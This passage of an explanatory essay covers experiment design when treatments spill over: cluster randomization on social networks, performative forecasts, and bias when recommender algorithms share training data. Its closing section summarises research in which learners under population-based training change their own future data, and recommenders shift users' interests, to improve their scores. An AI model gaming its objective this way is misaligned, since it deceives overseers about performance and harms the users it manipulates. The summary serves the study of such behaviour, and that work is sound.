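Some departments in the study shared a building or a floor, but Duflo and Saez argue that staff dealt mostly with people in their own department and that contact between departments was mainly among senior staff. They expected any mismatch between departments and real social circles to make their estimates of social effects too small.

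Share price forecasts fit this assumption poorly, because selling can spread from one industry to another. Dividing readers instead of questions works better where outcomes are local, as with patients in separate hospitals or farmers in separate villages.

### Forecasts for some farmers and not others

Rudder and Viviano (2024), in *Learning from Weather Forecasts and Short-Run Adaptation*, worked with a phone service for about 400,000 cotton growers in 35 Pakistani tehsils (districts roughly the size of a US county). All the growers received automated calls with farming advice, and the treatment group also received forecasts two days ahead. The researchers randomly varied the share of growers in each tehsil who got the forecasts.

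Growers without forecasts in tehsils where a high share of growers received them were 22 to 46 percent more likely to avoid rainy days when irrigating or spreading fertilizer and pesticides than growers without forecasts in low-share tehsils. They were also more likely to report discussing the weather with other farmers. These comparisons may understate the contamination, because even the low-share tehsils contained farmers who received forecasts and could pass them on.

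Rudder and Viviano also estimate that the spillover levels off once between 50 and 70 percent of farmers get forecasts. If spillover in forecast holdouts followed the same pattern, cutting the release rate from 95 to 75 percent would barely reduce contamination of the withheld labels.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) did use silent groups in *The value of forecasts*. In 2022 they randomized 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, offering a forecast of the monsoon's arrival in 100, insurance against a late monsoon in 50 and neither in the other 100. They offered the same thing to every farmer they sampled in a village. They also kept a minimum distance between villages to keep information from spreading between them. This precaution was sensible because 42 percent of farmers reported getting information about the coming season from farmers outside their village, and 63 percent from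 farmers within it.

The team looked for spillover within villages by surveying two or three households in each forecast village that had not been offered the forecast, and comparing them with similar households in control villages. They found no evidence that the forecast had changed these neighbours' beliefs, but the test was very weak. The estimated difference in the expected arrival date was 0.066 kartes, a local unit of about two weeks, with a standard error of 2.139. This is consistent with a shift of about two months in either direction, while farmers who were offered the forecast moved their beliefs only about two and a half days closer to the predicted date. Burlig and colleagues caution that spillovers may appear once farmers have more experience with the forecast, or through copied crop choices and price changes. A distance buffer would not stop a change in crop prices from reaching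 the control villages.

Comparing averages can miss contamination when its effects cancel out. In the study by Burlig and colleagues, the forecast was for a monsoon of average timing. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon cut the land they cultivated by 22 percent, and those who had expected a late one increased it by 21 percent. Averaged over all farmers, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Similarly, if released forecasts push some withheld outcomes up and others down, silent and open groups can have the same average even though most of the labels have moved. Burlig and colleagues found the opposing responses because they had asked farmers what they expected before giving anyone the forecast. Operators of a holdout could likewise sort questions by the market's expectations before the first release, and compare silent and open groups within each category.

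## Social-network experiments that measure and limit their own contamination

Duflo and Saez could randomize by department because the university's staff already worked in departments. Social-network users do not fall into separate groups, because their circles of friends overlap and chains of friendship link almost everyone. Companies that wanted trustworthy experiments had to build groups from the record of who knows whom and decide when to count a user as unaffected by what their friends received.

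An online company usually tries out a change with an A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new version and leaves the rest with the old one. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that tests a new colour scheme. The colours on one person's screen do not affect anyone else's searches, so each group shows what would happen if everybody had that version. Now suppose a company tests a messaging feature by giving it to Ana but not to her friend Ben. Ana uses it less than she would if Ben had it too, and Ben may write more than he would if nobody had it, because Ana keeps messaging him.

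Some features reach users' friends by design. Edward Kao's 2017 thesis, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, cites a very large Facebook experiment on election turnout where some messages encouraged people to vote and others also told them which of their friends had voted.

Ben corresponds to the withheld question in a forecast holdout. The operators want to know how he would behave if nobody had the feature, but he has a friend who has it, which may affect his behavior.

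### Deciding who counts as unaffected

In principle, Ben could respond differently to every possible assignment of the feature. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2017), by Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii, gave the field its usual framework. It reduces the number of cases with an exposure mapping, a function that turns the whole assignment into a short description of what reached one user. A simple mapping has four values: neither Ben nor his friends have the feature, only Ben has it, only his friends have it, or both do. The experimenter then assumes that Ben's outcome is the same under every assignment that gives the same value.

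Ugander and colleagues need to recognise only the users who live, in effect, in a world where everybody has the feature or in a world where nobody does. They offer several conditions for this. In the version for the world without the feature, these include:

- Full neighbourhood exposure: the user and all of the user's friends lack the feature.
- Fractional exposure: the user and at least a share $q$ of the user's friends lack it.
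- Core exposure: the user belongs to a set of people without the feature, each of whom has at least a share $q$ of their friends inside the same set. This also limits what can arrive through friends of friends.

The experimenter chooses among these conditions without knowing which is true. A loose condition biases the estimate by including users whom the feature has slightly affected, while a strict one makes it noisy by leaving few users to average over. If a coin flip decides whether each user gets the feature, and Ben, who did not get it, has nine friends, the chance that none of them got it is 1 in 512. The chance that at least seven did not is 46 in 512, or 9 percent. Ugander and colleagues accept that an experimenter may prefer some bias in exchange for less noise.

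### Randomizing clusters of friends

If each user gets the feature independently with probability $p$, a user with $d$ friends has full exposure to the world without it with probability

$$(1-p)^{d+1}.$$

Every extra friend multiplies this by $1-p$ again. At $p = 0.5$, a user with ten friends qualifies once in 2,048 draws.

Graph cluster randomization raises these odds by assigning treatment to groups of connected users. Software divides the network into clusters of people with many ties to one another, and the experimenter flips one coin per cluster, so everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment. If a user and their friends are spread over $s$ clusters, the probability becomes $(1-p)^s$. With $p = 1/2$, it is 1 in 4 for a user whose ten friends fall into two clusters, including the user's own.

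Larger clusters keep more friendships inside them, but they leave fewer units to randomize. Ugander and colleagues calculate the best cluster size for a ring network in which everyone has two friends and users respond only when they and both friends have the feature. The best size is three, a user plus both friends. With 1,000 users, their formulas give a standard error of about 8.7 percent of the true effect when users are randomized individually, 7.0 percent with clusters of three neighbouring users, and 13 percent with clusters of 30.

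The gain from clustering is far greater when people have many friends. With single-user randomization, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of friends. Ugander and colleagues prove that well-chosen clusters keep the growth linear, provided that the number of people within $r+1$ steps of anyone is never more than a fixed multiple of the number within $r$ steps. This condition holds for networks where people know those who live nearby, but it is harder to meet when a few users know everybody.

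Users on the border between two clusters still have a low chance of being assigned to the same condition as all their neighbors under any fixed division. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) therefore draws the division at random, so that the same people are not always on the border.

### A worked estimate

Suppose six users, A to F, form a line in which each is friends with the next. The company puts A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in another, and flips a coin for each cluster to decide whether its users get the feature. Each user sends 2 messages a day, plus 1 if they have the feature, plus 2 times the share of their friends who have it. Each user therefore sends 5 messages a day if everyone has the feature and 2 if nobody does, so the true effect is 3.

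Suppose the coin flips assign the feature to A, B and C only. A and B send 5 messages each. C sends 4, because one of C's two friends lacks the feature. D sends 3, because one friend has it, and E and F send 2 each. A plain comparison of the two clusters gives 4.67 − 2.33 = 2.33, which is too low because C and D each have a friend in the other cluster.

The method of inverse-probability weighting discards C and D, who meet neither exposure condition, and weights everybody else by one over their probability of qualifying. A, B, E and F depend on one coin each, so their probability is 1/2 and their weight is 2. C and D depend on both coins, so their weight would have been 4. The estimate divides the weighted sums by the number of users:

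$$\frac{2\times5 + 2\times5}{6} - \frac{2\times2 + 2\times2}{6} = 3.33 - 1.33 = 2.$$

The table repeats this for all four ways the coins can fall.

| Clusters with the feature | Estimated messages if everybody had it | Estimated messages if nobody had it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13.33 | 0 | 13.33 |
| A, B, C only | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| D, E, F only | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 5.33 | −5.33 |
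| Average | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The average is exactly right, but no single draw comes close to it, and an experimenter gets only one draw. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users helps a lot. When A, B and C have the feature, this version gives 20/4 − 8/4 = 3. Yuan, Altenburger and Kooti (2021) use it in *Causal Network Motifs* because they consider the unbiased version's variance too high, and they argue that the small bias this introduces rarely matters in large samples.

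The weights matter most when popular users behave differently from others. A user with two friends often has no exposed friend, but a user with two hundred almost always has at least one, so an unweighted average of unexposed users mostly describes people with few friends. Yuan and colleagues estimate each user's probability of landing in each condition by simulating the random assignment many times and counting how often it happens.

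Cluster randomization and weighting can also reduce bias separately. In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) give conditions under which each provably does so, even when interference may reach across the whole network. In their simulations, which vary the network and the users' behaviour, bias and total error fall substantially.

Only the third column of the table matters for a forecast holdout, because it estimates the uncontaminated outcome. The operators would have to weight each withheld question in training the way the company weights its users. Without weights, a predictor would learn mainly from obscure questions that are related to few others.

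### Running both designs at once

An experimenter may not know whether interference is large enough to justify the noise of cluster randomization. *Detecting Network Effects* (Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2017) describes a test for interference developed for LinkedIn. The experimenter divides the network into clusters and randomly assigns each cluster to one of two arms, then randomizes the feature by user in one arm and by cluster in the other. The feature's effect is estimated separately in each arm. If no user affects another, both arms estimate the same quantity, so a gap larger than chance would produce is evidence of interference. Running both arms at the same time keeps a seasonal change from being mistaken for interference.

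Suppose a large network follows the same rule as the messaging example. Assigning the feature by a coin flip for each user gives a difference of about 1, because users with and without the feature have, on average, the same share of friends who have it. If clusters contain half of each user's friends, the cluster arm gives a difference of about 2. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the gap of 1 has a standard error of 0.5. Without interference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The test would correctly detect interference, but both arms would underestimate the true effect of 3.

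A gap therefore shows that interference exists but does not measure all of it. The absence of a gap proves less, because if the clusters were unrelated to who knows whom, both arms would give 1 however strongly friends influenced one another.

Operators of a holdout could run the same test by withholding individual questions in half of their question groups and, in the other half, withholding some groups entirely and releasing the rest. This resembles the silent and open groups of two-stage randomization, except that it also includes fully released groups.

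### When nobody has the network

A company often has no record of who influences whom. The estimators that Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens studied still work without one, but they do not recover the uncontaminated outcome. Michael Leung's *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (2022) requires knowing the network but not an exact exposure mapping, because it assumes only that influence weakens with distance, not that it stops after a fixed number of steps.

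Causal message passing, which Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati introduced in 2024, uses data over time instead of data on the network. The experimenter varies the share of treated units, records average outcomes and other summaries of them in each period, and fits a rule that predicts the next period's outcomes from the current ones and the share treated. Running the rule forward with nobody treated, and again with everybody treated, produces estimates of the two scenarios the experimenter wants to compare. The method assumes that influence spreads in the same way throughout the experiment.

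In a simplified version for the retailers, suppose the fitted rule is that the percentage of share prices falling next week equals 15, plus half of this week's percentage, plus 5 times the fraction of forecasts released. At a release rate of 95 percent, the percentage settles at 39.5. If the release rate is then set to zero, the percentage falls to 34.75 the next week, then 32.4, and eventually 30, which is the clean rate. The operators can learn the 5 only if they have varied the release rate, because at a constant 95 percent the data could not separate the effect of the forecasts from the 15 that would occur anyway.

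In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) checked the method on two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. The participants provided a service to customers, as ride-sharing drivers do, and could affect one another through shared customers. The table gives the direction of each estimated effect, with an asterisk where it was significant at the 5 percent level.

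| Experiment and measure | Ignoring interference | Using the network | Using only the time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first measure | Positive* | Negative | Negative* |
| A, second measure | Positive | Negative | Negative* |
| A, main measure | Negative | Positive* | Positive* |
| B, first measure | Positive | Positive | Positive* |
| B, second measure | Positive* | Positive | Positive |
| B, main measure | Positive | Negative | Negative |

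The time-series method agreed with the network method on the direction of the effect in all six rows, while the method that ignored interference agreed in two. In experiment A, an increase in the main measure meant the change had made things worse, and ignoring interference would have hidden this. But Tan and colleagues report only directions and significance, so readers cannot tell how close the estimates were. The two methods that account for interference disagreed on significance in three of the six rows. Nobody knows the true effects, and members of the team had helped develop both of these methods.

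The approach suits forecast questions that recur regularly, such as those about share prices, better than questions about a one-time event, such as an election. Like the dilution formula, it can correct averages but not the label of a particular question.

### When the mapping misses something

Yuan and colleagues point out that the pattern of a user's friendships may matter, as well as the number of friends who have a feature. In some studies, people adopted a product more readily when the friends who used it did not know one another, and in others less readily. Their method groups users by such patterns and uses the data to find which distinctions affect the outcome.

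Friends can also differ in how strongly they respond to treatment. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, consider a person with two treated neighbours, one who benefits a lot and passes the benefit on, and one who barely benefits and passes on almost nothing. They prove that no model can describe this if it summarises the neighbours' treatments and their responsiveness separately, because the spillover depends on which neighbour was treated.

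Responsiveness is hard to observe, and estimating it from people's visible traits can make predictions of spillover worse. In one set of simulations, a model given each person's true responsiveness predicted spillover with an error of about 14 percent. With estimates based on visible traits, the error was 24.5 percent when people differed little in hidden ways and 51.9 percent when they differed a lot. When they differed a lot, a model with no information about responsiveness did better, at 45.6 percent. A small pilot, in which the experimenter treats a random few people and measures their response before it has had time to spread, reduced the error in that case to 19.1 percent. All the outcomes were simulated, including those on two real social networks, so the results show that a counting rule can fail but not how often it does.

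An exposure mapping for forecasts has the same problem if it counts released forecasts on related companies, because it gives a bankruptcy warning that emptied a lender's accounts the same weight as a routine forecast nobody read. The equivalent of the pilot would be to record how a company's own share price moves in the minutes after a release, before other prices react.

### Other people's forecasts as exposure

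Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe exposure in terms of the content of the forecasts. For most of the paper, they assume that a prediction about a person affects only that person's outcome. They drop this assumption in an appendix, because people may share their predictions on social media or in conversation and feel envious or encouraged. There they assume that the predictions made about everyone else affect person $i$ only through a summary, $G_i$. $G_i$ might be the average prediction in the whole population, the predictions for $i$'s closest friends, or how $i$'s own prediction compares with those of peers.

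Their example uses the average prediction among a person's neighbours:

$$Y_i = g(X_i) + \alpha \hat{Y}_i + \beta G_i.$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of known facts about person $i$, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the prediction about them, $\alpha$ is the strength of that prediction's effect, and $\beta$ is the weaker effect of their neighbours' predictions.

Suppose ten related companies would each earn 20 without any forecasts, a withheld forecast counts as zero, $\alpha = 0.3$, and $\beta = 0.2$. A forecast of 40 for all ten companies then comes true, since 20 + 12 + 8 = 40. If the operators withhold one company's forecast and release the others, that company earns 28 instead of 20. Its label is therefore 8 too high, and the whole error comes through $G_i$.

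Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors want developers to record every prediction next to the outcome, and then train another model to predict the outcome from both the known facts and the prediction that people received. This model can estimate what would happen under a new predictor before anyone deploys it, without withholding forecasts from any user.

A predictor normally gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, so the data never show what the same person would have done after a different prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the effect of the prediction cannot be separated from the effect of the facts. They tested this on Californian census records of income, adding an artificial effect of predictions. With an ordinary predictor, the further model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, and it did worse under a new predictor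 than a model that ignored predictions. After they added a small amount of random noise to the predictions, it did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new predictor.

Rounding predictions is an alternative to adding noise if the facts and the prediction affect the outcome separately, because two nearly identical people on either side of a rounding threshold receive different predictions. So is using a predictor more complicated than the relationship it predicts. In all these cases, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise moving to new predictors gradually, because the estimates become less reliable the further a new predictor departs from the old one.

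The appendix shows that this method can still work despite spillover. If neighbours always receive the same average prediction as the person in question, the further model learns the combined effect $\alpha + \beta$, here 0.5, even if nobody measures $G_i$. This is the right figure for a change that affects everybody's predictions. An experiment that changed one person's prediction at a time would measure only 0.3.

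The appendix does not discuss how to draw the noise in this case, but the choice changes the estimate. If the operators add separate noise to each of the ten companies' forecasts, one company's forecast can move while the average of the other nine hardly does. The model then learns an effect of 0.3 and estimates that a company would earn 28 without a forecast, the same contaminated figure the holdout gives. If the operators instead move all ten forecasts up or down together, the model learns 0.5 and estimates 20, the clean figure. Operators who record predictions therefore still need to know which questions affect one another.

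The method has other drawbacks for someone who wants clean outcomes. It estimates what happens after a forecast of 30 or 40 percent is released, but not what happens when no forecast is released, so the operators would still need to withhold forecasts on some questions. Like the dilution formula, it also brings the outcomes of released forecasts back into training. Users may object as well. A lender that added noise to its risk predictions would in effect set interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation does not currently allow.

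### The checkerboard test

An operator may first want to know whether the predictions have any effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, by Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, offers a test for performative drift, their term for changes in incoming data caused by a model's own predictions. Ordinary drift detectors can detect changes in the data but cannot tell whether the model caused them.

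Their test replaces the model with a fixed pattern. In a simple example, each case has one measured feature and belongs to one of two classes. The test divides the feature's range into bands and predicts class 1 in one band, class 0 in the next, and so on, regardless of the true class. It swaps the predictions after a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, so they form a checkerboard when plotted by time and feature value. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases of a class should become more common in bands where the pattern predicts that class, but not in the other bands. The test measures this growth by comparing the first and last 100 cases of each period between swaps, then checks whether it differs between the two kinds of band. Changes with other causes do not usually follow the pattern.

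In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. Up to 20 percent of runs without feedback produced false alarms, although the significance threshold was 1 percent. On two of three real data sets with artificial feedback added, the test found all but the weakest effects. It failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions in which only 0.172 percent belonged to the rarer class.

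Gower-Winter and colleagues did not test the method on a network, but one of their experiments produced something close to spillover. When a prediction led to new cases that looked rather different from the original one, some of these fell into a neighbouring band, where the pattern predicted the other class. Detection rates dropped as the bands became narrower, except when the feedback was strongest. Spillover between related questions would have the same effect. Suppose a matching prediction makes similar cases 10 percent more common. If the growth stays within the band, the test compares 10 percent with zero. If neighbouring bands grow by 6 percent, it compares 10 with 6, and if every band grows equally, it finds no difference. Wide bands reduce the problem because they contain more of the spillover, as clusters do on a social network.

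Other predictors in use at the same time also weaken the test. Detection had already fallen noticeably when a deployed model with its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases. Such a model can push the data into a stable state, which leaves no drift to detect even though the model's influence is at its greatest. A forecaster whose copies all publish the same answer could be in this position.

Operators would learn from a positive result that they need a holdout, but they would not get clean labels. The test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for a pre-eclampsia score.

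### Ten thousand questions in groups of ten

Cluster randomization carries over directly to forecasts if operators can sort their questions into related groups. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 10,000 questions in 1,000 groups of ten and wants to withhold 5 percent of the forecasts, or 500.

If the operator withholds single questions at random, a withheld question is clean only if its nine relatives are also withheld, which has probability $0.05^9$, or about 2 in a trillion. Among 500 withheld questions, the expected number of clean ones is about one billionth. A looser exposure condition does not help at this release rate, because the chance that at least seven of the nine relatives are withheld is still only about 1 in 40 million. Inverse-probability weighting does not help either, because any clean question would need a weight of about ten trillion.

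If the operator withholds 50 whole groups, all 500 questions are clean, provided that groups do not affect one another. But related questions tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than independent ones. With groups of $m = 10$ and a within-group correlation of $r = 0.3$, the multiplier from the comparison of judges, $1 + (m-1)r$, is 3.7, so the 500 questions provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

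Withholding single questions avoids most of this loss. Each withheld question has on average only 0.45 withheld relatives, so the 500 questions are worth about 440 independent ones, though their labels may be contaminated. Withholding whole groups keeps the labels clean but leaves the equivalent of only 135 independent questions. If the true rate of price falls is about 30 percent, the standard error of the average is 3.9 percentage points with 135 questions and 2.2 with 440. Withholding whole groups therefore gives a lower squared error once contamination exceeds about 3.3 points. With 100,000 questions, that threshold drops to about 1 point.

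Larger groups would contain more of the links between questions, but 25 groups of twenty, with the same correlation, would provide only about as much information as 75 independent questions.

### Drawing the graph of related questions

The calculation depends on grouping related questions correctly. A social network has a record of friendships because users declare them, but nobody keeps a list of which questions are related. An operator could link companies that share an industry, a supplier or a lender, but this misses links that run through readers, such as a fund that owns shares in both a clothing retailer and a shipping line.

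Past data could reveal such links, but only if they predate the first release. Yuan and colleagues warn experimenters to measure a network before the treatment begins, because the treatment can change who interacts with whom. With forecasts, for example, two share prices may have fallen together last year only because the same readers saw two forecasts. A graph drawn from last year's prices would then show the predictor's influence as an economic link. Older data avoid this problem but leave out new companies and connections.

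Questions also arrive one at a time, and the operator must decide on each before seeing the next. Some questions, such as "Will the retailer buy the shipping line?", belong to two groups. If the operator is withholding one group and releasing the other, any answer to such a question reveals something about the withheld group.

Questions related to nearly everything, such as whether the central bank will raise interest rates, are the hardest to assign to a cluster. If the operator randomizes that question separately and releases its forecast 95 percent of the time, each release exposes every withheld group at once. Merging all the groups it touches would leave a single cluster and nothing to randomize. The operator could permanently withhold the forecasts on the ten most connected questions, only 0.1 percent of the total, but these are probably the forecasts that people want most.

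## Recommendation systems that learn from each other's data

Grouping related questions limits how much people influence each other, but two systems can also influence each other through shared training data. When a video service tests a new recommendation algorithm on some of its users, it often trains both the old and new algorithms on everyone's viewing records. The videos that the new algorithm shows then affect what the old one learns, and so what it recommends to the other users.

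A feedback loop forms when a model's predictions change the data its developers later train it on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes several kinds. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions determine which cases are recorded, as when a lender has repayment data only on the loans it approved. In an outcome feedback loop, the prediction changes the label itself, as in the earlier example of the bank's interest rates. The effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

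Feedback loops are harder to find when they run through a second system. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned of this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), using the example of two investment companies with separate stock-prediction models. An improvement or a bug in one company's model may change what the other company buys, and neither company's engineers would find the link in their own code.

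### Why a shared pool favours the wrong algorithm

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, study the bias that arises when a company compares two recommendation algorithms that learn from each other's data. Suppose the new algorithm shows many recently published videos and learns which ones people like. If its data goes into a shared pool, the old algorithm can recommend the popular videos without having tried the unpopular ones, so it performs better than it would alone. The experiment is meant to compare giving everybody the new algorithm with giving it to nobody, and in neither case would one algorithm have the other's data.

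They call the resulting error symbiosis bias. It violates the half of SUTVA that requires each treatment to come in a single version, because the same algorithm trained on different data is a different treatment. In their model, the engagement of user $i$ is

$$Y_i = \beta_{z_i} + M\,\delta_{z_i} + \sum_j \gamma_{z_i z_j}\,w_{ij}.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ has the new algorithm and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is what the algorithm achieves without other users' records. $M$ is the number of items it can recommend, and $\delta$ is the gain from each additional item. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s records inform the recommendations for user $i$, and $\gamma_{z_i z_j}$ is the value of those records, which can depend on both users' algorithms.

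In the simplest case, records are equally useful to both algorithms, so records from users of the old algorithm are worth $\gamma_0$ and those from users of the new one are worth $\gamma_1$. If each user's weights add up to 1, a plain comparison overstates the new algorithm's effect by $\gamma_0 - \gamma_1$, which favors whichever algorithm produces less useful data.

Brennan and colleagues compare the shared pool with other designs. In data diversion, each algorithm trains only on the records of its own users. Cluster randomization keeps the pool shared and assigns algorithms to groups of users with similar tastes. The numbers in the table are illustrative, for a case where each algorithm serves half the users, $\beta$ is 10 for the old algorithm and 11 for the new one, $\gamma_0 = 4$ and $\gamma_1 = 2$, and the number of items makes no difference.

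| Design | Users of the new algorithm | Users of the old algorithm | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm given to everybody (the truth) | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| Shared pool, users randomized singly | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Data diversion | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Clusters that contain 80% of each user's links | 13.2 | 13.8 | −0.6 |

With the shared pool, the company would adopt the worse algorithm. Data diversion removes only half of the error, because halving the number of users each algorithm learns from hurts the old algorithm more, as its records are more useful. In this example, clusters do better than data diversion whenever they contain more than half of the links.

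The old algorithm averages 14 when nobody has the new one. The estimate from data diversion is off by 2, while the estimate from the shared pool is off by 1. Separating the data prevents the systems from influencing each other but makes each one worse, which matters to operators who want to know how well a system would perform as well as which of the two is better.

### A simulated platform

The equation describes a settled state, so Brennan and colleagues also simulated a platform that changes over time, with 100 users, 1,000 items and 100 periods. Ten new items appear in each period, so the recommender always knows little about some items. Users differ in taste and tend to fall into groups. In each period, every user takes the item that looks best, favoring highly ranked ones, or takes nothing if no item seems good enough. They measured success by how often users take an item.

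Recommendations are random for the first ten periods. The experiment then compares two of four algorithms: one that is given each user's exact tastes, one that recommends at random, one that recommends items similar to those the user has taken, and one that recommends what similar users have taken. To find an algorithm's true success rate, the researchers run it on both sides of the experiment.

The shared pool distorted most of the comparisons. In the worst cases, it exaggerated an algorithm's success rate nearly tenfold. The error usually shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, which fits the explanation that it had been benefiting from the other algorithm's experiments with unfamiliar items.

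When users' tastes fell into clear groups, all the alternatives reduced the average size of the error. User-corpus co-diversion, in which the company splits the items as well as the users and shows each group of users only its own items, reduced it most. Cluster randomization reduced it least and gave noisier estimates, but the other two methods deprived the algorithms of data or items, which created a new error in the opposite direction. The ranking also depended on which algorithms were compared. When the company tested the similar-users algorithm against the similar-items one, co-diversion had the largest error if tastes were strongly grouped, and the shared pool and the clusters had the largest if tastes were not.

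Data diversion is especially unfair to a new algorithm with few users, because that algorithm has little data to learn from. As a remedy, Brennan and colleagues mention giving the two algorithms equally small groups and leaving everyone else on the old algorithm, outside the analysis. Nian Si's method instead keeps the shared pool but gives a record less weight in training an algorithm if that algorithm would probably not have produced it. This requires the company to estimate how likely each algorithm was to make each recommendation.

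### Countries without the new algorithm

Brennan and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The company randomly assigned countries to a new algorithm that recommended more recent content. If data from the treated countries had leaked into recommendations elsewhere, viewers in untreated countries should also have started watching more recent content, especially where their tastes resembled those of treated countries.

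Untreated countries consumed more recent content the more their users' viewing histories overlapped with those of users in treated countries. Among treated countries, exposure to other treated countries made almost no difference. The influence therefore ran mainly from the algorithm that explored to the one that did not.

This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would normally provide, because the company assigned the algorithm at random but not the overlap between countries. The analysis also compares each country with itself before the experiment. Two countries with similar tastes may follow the same trends for other reasons, or their viewers may tell each other what to watch. Brennan and colleagues say that the analysis does not rigorously establish how much the bias falls with better clusters.

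### When the error reverses the result

A company may tolerate a biased estimate if it still identifies the better algorithm. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when a biased estimate still does so. They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it must learn. Their example is a platform that recommends one of several cleaning companies to each customer and sees only the resulting ratings. An algorithm's regret is the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

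A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. In the simulations, one company succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. In 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases, the better company fails its first customer and the worse one satisfies its first. The greedy algorithm then never recommends the better company again, because that company's average rating stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. Each later customer's chance of success is 0.6 lower than it would be with the better company, so regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

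Suppose the greedy algorithm shares data with one that sometimes tries other companies. Those trials correct the greedy algorithm's early mistakes, while the other algorithm's customers receive any bad recommendations that result. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of customers. The greedy algorithm does better in the experiment, but it would do much worse if it served every customer.

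If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the experiment still identifies the better one, because the worse one keeps losing reward on unnecessary trials whether or not it shares data. The proofs cover particular families of bandit algorithms. In simulations of another method, where the algorithms differed in how accurate their initial beliefs were, sharing data also did not change which algorithm won.

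Operators often don't know in advance whether an algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues propose checking for this during the gradual rollout that many companies already use. If the overall average falls as the apparent winner receives more users, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's trials. But the stages of a rollout happen at different times, so a seasonal fall in demand could produce the same pattern.

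A forecast holdout is also a kind of exploration, because some users go without a forecast so that the operators can learn from clean outcomes. Suppose a company compares a forecaster that has a holdout with one that releases everything, and trains both on a pool that includes the holdout's outcomes. The second forecaster will probably do better, because it gets the clean labels without withholding any forecasts. Once the company gives that forecaster to everybody, there are no new clean labels. The rollout check might miss this, because published forecasts can become more accurate as contamination gets worse, as they did in the example of the 26 companies.

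### Learners that can make their own future data easier

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a training method favours a learner that changes its own future data. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. They call the incentive to cause it hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and they wanted to know which training methods reveal it.

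In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes its error on the second, for a total of about 1.25. The learner passes the test if it doesn't shift its predictions to get this lower total.

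Ordinary gradient descent passes the test because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the error in the current round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The score was the error in the last round of each interval. A learner that has been predicting more than 0.5 has an easy number to predict in that round, so the method tends to copy it. With population-based training, learners often failed the test, although the researchers had not changed the definition of error. The experiment thus produced the same difference between fitting and selection described for the retailer's shares.

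Their second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own earlier choices. Its designers set it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training sometimes led it to cooperate with its future self, and so did Q-learning, a common method that estimates the reward to expect from each action.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They ran one copy of the environment per learner and moved every learner to a different copy after each round, so a learner that makes the next round easier benefits whichever learner arrives next. The method requires more learners than rounds between selections, so that no learner returns before the next selection to a copy it has altered. It also requires that the copies do not affect one another.

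Context swapping worked in both tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations could change users' interests and drive some users away. There, recommenders trained with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than other recommenders did. Krueger and colleagues had built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify a shift but not how common such shifts are on real platforms.

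Forecasters could rotate in a similar way, with each version covering retailers one month and shipping lines the next, so that no version is graded on a market it has already influenced. But share prices in one industry affect those in another, so the environments would not be separate, as the method requires. A developer's choice of a new release every few months is also a selection step, and a forecast can easily influence events within that time.

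### What a distorted sample can still teach

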